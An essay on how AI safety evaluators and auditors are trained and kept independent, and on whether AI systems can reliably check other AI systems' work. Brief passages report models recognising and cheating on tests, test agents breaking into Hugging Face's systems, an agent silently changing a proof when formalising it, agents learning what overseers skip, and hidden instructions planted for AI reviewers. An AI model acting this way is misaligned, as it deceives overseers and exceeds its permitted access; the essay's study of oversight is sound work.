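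The UK AI Security Institute is one of the largest government groups doing this work. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and had tested over 30 models since late 2023. That year it advertised most jobs at salaries between £65,000 and £145,000. Anthropic advertised safety research jobs in America at salaries starting around $300,000, not counting shares, so a developer could easily outbid the institute for people the institute had trained.

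Universities also train evaluators. For example, a Princeton group published a comparison of AI agents in 2025 based on more than 20,000 test runs, which cost about $40,000. Students can learn a lot about designing tests from this kind of work. But university groups mostly work with models that anyone can buy access to, and they rarely see how a developer trained a model or how its staff use it.

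Many senior evaluators learned their work at AI developers. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026. AVERI's founding paper, which has 47 co-authors, defines four levels of assurance that an audit can give (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

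People also move from auditors to developers. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak of the UK institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research led a paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models. Both later joined OpenAI, where Korbak became the technical contact for two outside evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed both for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. They believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

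### What evaluators learn only from the newest systems

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent 100 opportunities to sabotage a piece of software and it takes none. The agent may be safe, or it may have recognised the test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that models increasingly cheat in evaluations and learn when someone is evaluating them. To tell a safe agent from one that recognised the test, the evaluator needs to have read many records of what this model does in tests and in ordinary work. Experience with last year's model helps less, because that model may have shown more obvious signs of recognising a test.

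An evaluator can't get all of the experience she needs from released models. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and they often show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that the gap between what developers have internally and what anyone has meaningfully overseen should not grow arbitrarily large. An evaluator who sees only released models will be more out of practice the larger that gap is.

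Early access has already helped government evaluators. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation understand a new agent before testing it. The center's staff then found two security flaws in the agent. OpenAI's engineers thought attackers could not exploit the flaws until the evaluators combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. This work required knowledge of both ordinary computer security and how the agent was built.

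Even experienced evaluators have to learn a lot on the spot, as an investigation in the summer of 2026 shows. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to find out why. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI supplied a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. A newcomer might not have noticed the gaps.

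Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later said that the field lacks "good approaches for understanding/overseeing the activity and aims of AI" when many agents work together (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Nobody can teach such methods in a course yet, so newcomers will have to learn by working on such cases alongside people like him. The laboratories that failed to copy a laser from written instructions had a similar problem, although someone already knew how to build the laser.

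If evaluators learn mainly from unreleased systems, whoever controls access to those systems also controls the evaluators' training. OpenAI gives its assessors fairly narrow access. They cannot read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

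Other restrictions make it harder for evaluators to learn from each other. Transluce, which is checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests, may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Developers have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once, because an evaluator could carry a trade secret to a rival. That concern is legitimate, but an evaluator who has seen only one company's safeguards cannot easily tell whether they are unusually weak.

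Anthropic gives evaluators access in three tiers. Those in the first do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, and METR, in the third, has access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it may expand the access of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, after its current review. The arrangement is a little like surgical training, except that the company under examination, rather than a senior surgeon, decides when someone is ready for more.

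### Experienced hires and fellowships

Developers have unintentionally been training future auditors, because some of their employees later leave to become evaluators. This source of auditors may shrink. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more people with "lots and lots of experience", "because the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does much of that work.

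The article's headline is stronger than Clark's statement. He described a shift towards experienced people, did not rule out hiring beginners, and was speaking about one company. But many researchers learned why experiments fail by running other people's, and an evaluator needs that knowledge when a developer shows her a reassuring result.

Anthropic pays newcomers to learn safety research. Its fellowship gives each person a mentor and a research project for several months. It planned to take 10 to 15 people in its first cohort, in 2025, and by the end of that year it offered $3,850 a week. OpenAI announced a fellowship in April 2026, with funding and mentorship for independent researchers, according to Foxxe Labs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Safety Fellowships as Reasoning Transparency Window Closes* (2026).

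The fellowships do not contradict Clark, because a company can hire fewer beginners for its ordinary work and still pay to train a small, carefully chosen group. But the fellowships replace only part of what a junior job taught. Anthropic's fellows mostly use openly available models and the public version of Claude, so they learn to design and run experiments but see little of the internal systems that an auditor has to examine. Many fellows also go on to work at Anthropic, which reported in late 2025 that more than 40 percent of the first cohort had joined full-time.

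MATS, a programme based in Berkeley that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, is independent of the developers, though some of its mentors work for them. In a 2024 survey, about 78 percent of the former participants who replied were working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. People who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. Marius Hobbhahn, a former participant, co-founded the auditor Apollo Research, which suggests that such a programme can train future auditors as well as future employees of the developers.

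### Paid, admitted or hired by the company under audit

Accenture is the clearest case of financial dependence. Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. An unfavourable report could therefore lose Accenture business worth far more than the evaluation fee. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

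The new laws address this, but not very precisely. Illinois auditors may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. California forbids an audit if the auditor has a business relationship "that would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence, but lets licensed accountants follow their own professional code instead. A joint business group seems to be the kind of relationship the California rule targets, though Accenture could argue that Faculty's evaluators are separate enough from the group.

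METR says in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access and free use of their models. It has been willing to criticise these companies. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey, citing METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

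But an evaluator that takes no money can still depend on being invited back. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, and said they had left out nothing important to their conclusions except what OpenAI had redacted as confidential. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after an incident had influenced their judgment calls in drafting and editing the report. This admission is probably the best available evidence of how access affects what evaluators write.

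Anthropic says that money for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Developers would then no longer pay their evaluators directly, but they would still control evaluators' access. Government licensing could help with both problems. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, under which licensed organisations would verify companies' safety measures. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft it, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients.

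An auditor's hope of a future job with the company is harder to regulate. The California act bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they take part in its audit. Earlier drafts would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final version does not. An auditor can therefore apply to work at OpenAI as soon as she finishes auditing it, and she may already have that job in mind when she decides how strongly to word a criticism.

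The act is stricter about movement in the other direction. Someone who had a significant part in the work under audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before she can audit it. This keeps former employees from judging their own work, but it also gives their inside knowledge time to go out of date. The problem is worse than in accounting, because a client's books will be much the same after a year, while an AI company may have replaced the models its former employee knew.

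### Auditors before there was an auditing profession

Company auditors started out with even fewer qualifications than AI auditors. A British act of 1845, which applied to railways and similar companies, normally required an auditor to own at least one share in the company. Parliament wanted auditors to have a reason to protect the shareholders' money, though today's rules against financial interests would forbid them from owning that share. Many early auditors were shareholders with no training in accounts. They could employ accountants at the company's expense, and the railway scandals of the late 1840s created much work for those accountants.

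The professional bodies came later. Edinburgh's accountants received a royal charter in 1854, and the English institute followed in 1880 and soon introduced examinations. An articled clerk, or trainee, usually served five years with a practising accountant, and his family often paid the accountant a premium to take him. In Ide's model, novices have no savings to pay for a place, and the family's premium solved that problem only for those whose families had money. British law did not generally require company auditors to belong to a recognised professional body until 1948, about a century after it first required audits.

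Professional qualifications did not ensure that financial auditors were independent of their clients. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, and several of Enron's finance managers had worked for Andersen. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit. It also barred a firm from auditing a listed company for a year if someone who had worked on the audit became the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer. California's final act has no comparable rule for auditors who join an AI developer.

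Setting standards for AI auditing will probably not take a century, since legislators can borrow from accounting, as they did in the Illinois act. Accounting is a less encouraging precedent for training. The bookkeeping methods that clerks learned in their first year were still in use when they qualified, and companies' ledgers were similar enough that clerks could learn on small clients before moving to large ones. Small AI companies do not train frontier models, so trainee AI auditors have very few places to practise.

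A British act of 1844 also gave the auditors of many companies the right to inspect the books and to call on the company's staff for help, whereas AI evaluators have so far had to negotiate their access. SB 315 sets access requirements for its audits too, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but until 2028 evaluators depend on what each developer agrees to. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team, so an evaluator who wants to bring a trainee may first have to persuade the company she is assessing.

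## Could AI systems do the checking instead of human experts?

If AI systems could reliably check each other's work, it would matter much less whether an evaluator can bring a trainee into OpenAI's offices or whether law firms still train juniors. Professions have let skills lapse before without harm, and AI systems already review code, contracts and proofs. Whether they can replace human experts depends largely on how anyone would find out when an AI reviewer was wrong.

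### The case for letting the skill go

In the early 1950s, most programmers wrote in machine code or assembly language, which spell out a processor's individual instructions. Compilers made this mostly unnecessary by translating a more readable language into those instructions. When IBM released its FORTRAN compiler in 1957, many programmers doubted that its output could match handwritten code. Few programmers today could check a compiler's output by reading it, and hardly anyone thinks they should learn to. Calculators are another encouraging precedent. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculator use improved students' arithmetic and problem solving.

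AI systems have also overtaken experts on some questions in the experts' own fields. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists scored 65 percent in late 2023, while the best model scored 39 percent. Models passed the specialists within about a year. A reviewer who knows less than the system she is checking may do more harm than good by overruling it.

An AI reviewer can read every line of every change without approval fatigue. In mathematics, a computer can verify each logical step of a proof, so no expert has to read it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that, according to the company, its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to put it into checkable form and verify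 it. If a profession later needed a skill it had lost, AI tutors might teach it quickly.

For this argument to hold, AI reviewers only have to do better than the experts who would otherwise do the job. Even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment misgraded more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggested grade.

### Why a compiler is easier to trust

A compiler works from a specification, the language standard, which defines what a valid program must do. If the compiled version does something else, the compiler is at fault. The same input normally gives the same output, so one person can reproduce a fault another has reported. A single repair reaches everyone who uses the compiler. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues published a test in which they fed randomly generated programs to several C compilers and looked for disagreements. They found more than 325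 unknown bugs without anyone having to read through the compiled code.

The request "Make the payment software faster" doesn't fully specify what the company wants. An agent could meet it by removing the check for duplicate payments, and the new program may pass every test the company has. Nobody wrote down that customers must not pay twice, because everyone took it for granted. A second AI system may well guess this requirement, but it can't look up what the company wants in any standard.

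Companies can have engineers turn more rules into automatic tests, so that reviewers no longer have to remember them. But it takes expertise to know which tests to write, and someone has to update them when the business changes.

People who build compilers or hunt for security flaws still read assembly language, so that precedent supports having far fewer experts rather than none. The calculator studies are also limited, because the students mostly used calculators alongside ordinary arithmetic lessons. A junior lawyer whose AI system has drafted every contract since her first day has had no equivalent of those lessons. The older of the two reviews also found an exception in fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills.

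### How a weaker judge might check a stronger system

Confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. A lawyer may not notice that a freelancer's contract lacks a copyright clause, but if an AI reviewer flags the omission, she can confirm it in a minute. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that exploit this difference to let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than either chooses between them. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose.

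Debate has worked in some experiments. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 88 percent of the time after following a debate between two models that had read the story, compared with 60 percent without a debate.

Later results are less encouraging when the overseer is much weaker than the system it checks. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees the other. They measured the gap in strength with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91 percent. They estimated that with a 400-point gap, oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate, but only 10 percent of the time when the overseer had to find malicious code hidden in a program. These estimates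 already allow for a chain of AI overseers, each checking a stronger model. The games are simplified, so the comparison between them is more informative than the percentages.

AI reviewers may also share the blind spots of the systems they review. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

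Suppose a firm's AI system drafts 100 contracts and makes a serious mistake in 10 of them. The firm's AI reviewer caught 90 percent of human lawyers' mistakes in testing, so the firm expects one bad contract to get through. But if the reviewer catches only 40 percent of the AI drafter's mistakes, six get through. To discover this, the firm needs someone who can recognise those mistakes without help from either system.

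People can also deliberately manipulate AI reviewers. Some researchers have hidden instructions for the AI in their manuscripts, as the title of Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* suggests. Human readers can't see an instruction in white text on a white page, so it doesn't affect them.

### Experts as the standard of truth

Experiments on weak judges need correct answers to check the verdicts against. In the story experiment, the answers came from people who had read the stories. For GPQA, specialists wrote both the questions and the answers, so even the finding that models have overtaken experts depends on other experts' work. In a method called sandwiching, non-experts use an AI system to attempt a task beyond their own ability, and experts grade the result. These studies all test weak judges on questions that somebody could already answer, in the hope that the methods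 will keep working on questions that nobody can.

Human judgments also shape AI systems, because developers train models partly on people's ratings. Mitchell and colleagues describe how a tired overseer might approve plans that are easy to skim. If developers treat her approval as a sign of success, training then produces more plans of that kind. An agent might even learn which problems its overseer is unlikely to inspect. Mitchell and colleagues would therefore check approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight was. Developers can avoid tired raters by using AI ratings, but people then have fewer chances to correct the system.

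They also respond to the view that better training will make human oversight obsolete. They say that this view relies on advances nobody has demonstrated yet, and that regulations already require oversight. The first point is a good reason not to abandon the expertise yet. The second is weak, since a law can require something that is no longer useful.

### What a formal check covers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended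 on that manuscript, and revised 14 more. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

For the results with Lean proofs, the computer answers only one of the questions that a mathematician would ask.

| Question | Does Lean settle it? | Who can? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the theorem, as written in Lean, follow from the axioms? | Yes | |
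| Is it the theorem that people wanted proved? | No | Someone who knows the field and can read Lean |
| Is the argument in the written paper correct? | No | A mathematician who reads it |
| Is the result new? | No | Someone who knows the literature |
| Is it worth knowing? | No | People who work on related problems |

Differences between a written proof and its Lean version are easy to overlook. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. When asked to write this proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted it. Someone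 who saw only that the check had succeeded might conclude that the original proof was sound.

They found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof too. In one place, the paper claims a bound that requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. They do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But anyone who wants to build on the paper's method still has to check it in the ordinary way.

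AI helped with this criticism. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the Lean code matched that part of the paper, and it found the difference between four derivatives and five in less than four minutes, though they had already told it which lemma worried them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that when a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the manuscripts, it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". The AI reviewer may have caught a false proof or misjudged a correct one, and a reader who doesn't know the field can't tell which.

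Formal proof doesn't establish novelty either, because Lean accepts a correct proof whether or not the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, replied that GPT-5 had found existing solutions he had not known about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

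### Is it the theorem people wanted?

A later announcement shows how much expertise it can take to confirm that a computer has proved the intended theorem. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved the first part of the Millennium Prize Problem on Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The first part is to prove that the theory exists in a rigorous sense, and the second is to prove that it has a property called a mass gap.

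Five physicists assessed the claim by checking that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They could rely on the computer to check the logic, but they had to judge for themselves whether the statement was the right one.

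Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's proof does not meet the official description of the problem. He points out that the description excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes other properties, and he thinks OpenAI's proof is of this kind. Woit is a harsh critic of the whole announcement, but his objection could be right even if the Lean code contains no mistake, since he disputes what the code proves. In the proof's favor, the committee included Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Edward Witten, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone".

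The problem has no standard formal version that could settle this. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public attempt to write such versions, marks its Yang–Mills statement as incomplete and "not a valid target". Writing the missing statement or judging between Woit and the committee is a much smaller job than checking 1,147 pages line by line, but it still requires an understanding of quantum field theory that a beginner lacks.

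### More output than people can read

OpenAI said its staff took responsibility for the correctness of the AI-generated proofs when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026. Two months later, it described the 722 manuscripts it released as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. Part of the checking therefore passed to outside mathematicians. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and thought seven were relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Another mathematician found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

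Programmers face the same imbalance every day. Code output is growing faster than people's capacity to review it, as He and colleagues reported in July 2026. Mitchell and colleagues likewise note that agents produce steps faster than users can meaningfully check them. Hiring more experts can't solve this for long if output keeps doubling.

AI reviewers can help by choosing what experts read. Suppose a team can review only a quarter of the changes its agents make, and recognises 70 percent of the serious errors in what it reads. If it picks changes at random, it catches 17.5 percent of all serious errors. If an AI reviewer picks the riskiest quarter, and that quarter contains 80 percent of the serious errors, the team catches 56 percent, more than three times as many for the same amount of reading.

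The 80 percent is an assumption, and the team can test it only by also reading a random sample of the changes that the AI reviewer passed as safe. The sample must be large enough to contain some errors, and its readers must spot them without any hint that something is wrong. Using AI this way therefore means that a company needs fewer experts, but each one's skill matters more.

### Work that no living expert can judge alone

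Before today's AI existed, experts had already encountered work they could not fully check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, partly by computer, of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack equal spheres. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales and his colleagues then wrote a formal proof, finished in 2014, and used a computer to verify all of it. People still had to confirm that the formal statement expressed the Kepler conjecture.

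Most fields have nothing like Lean. Bisht and colleagues contrast mathematics, where a proof assistant can detect a mistake within seconds, with the search for new battery materials. A calculation of a material's stability may take hours and give only a rough answer, and making the material can take months. Someone then has to interpret the measurement, which may reflect the shape of the sample instead of the material itself. Researchers who have worked in the laboratory know about such problems but seldom write them down.

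In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) is more optimistic. He helped build Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to test them and revised them based on the results. He thinks such machines could study systems too complicated for unaided human scientists, and notes that nature, unlike a business rival, isn't trying to deceive anyone. An experiment can replace an expert's reading of an argument, as when a clinical trial shows that a drug works even though nobody understands why. But some mistakes take years to appear or do irreversible harm, and people would want to catch those before the experiment.

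Machines can learn some of what experts know from experience if people record it. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a model trained on chemists' unpublished failures predicted successful reactions better than experienced chemists did. Experts also don't always judge unexpected results well. In 1982, Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern that accepted theory ruled out, and colleagues were hostile for years, though he later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a model trained on the literature of the time would have rejected it too.

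There is still little evidence on whether AI can judge its own research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly. Two cases prove little about research in general, and people may be harsh judges of work on a question they have already answered their own way. Still, the agents could do every practical step without producing research these experts would accept, and it took people who had worked on the same questions to recognise that.

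### Could an AI tutor bring the skill back?

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2006 because satellites made it seem unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disable the satellites. Restarting was fairly easy because textbooks existed and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject. A profession that needed to revive a skill in similar circumstances could probably do so faster with AI tutors, which have taught some students well in trials.

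Recovery would be harder if nobody had kept the skill. Suppose law firms discover that their AI systems have misread a type of clause for years. They want to train lawyers to find the affected contracts, but an AI tutor built on the same model may teach the same misreading, and nobody is left to notice. An independent tutor would avoid that problem, but even if it cut the time needed to train an expert from eight years to four, the affected contracts would stay in force for those four years unless someone else could find them.

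### Insufficient or unnecessary?

Experts are unnecessary for a task only if the results are at least as good without them. Critics of human oversight often have strong evidence that experts miss too many errors, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that employers can do without experts. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of an AI system's serious errors is not enough, but without her those errors would get through too, unless an AI reviewer caught the same ones.

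AI systems can probably already do the checking for some tasks. If an AI system matches invoices to payments, its mistakes soon show up in the bank balance, and a company can compare months with and without a human reviewer. In some experiments, people working with AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that removing the reviewer sometimes improves the result. For the contract with a missing clause, the outcome may not be known for ten years, and until then the main evidence that the AI reviewer is reliable is the opinion of someone who knows contract law.

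A profession that used AI for most of its checking might need only a few experts, to write the specifications, label the test cases and investigate when AI reviewers disagree. These experts would have to be better than most of today's overseers, because they would mainly see cases the AI could not resolve. Professions have found people that good by training many juniors and seeing who excelled, and nobody has yet shown how to produce such experts from a much smaller group of trainees.
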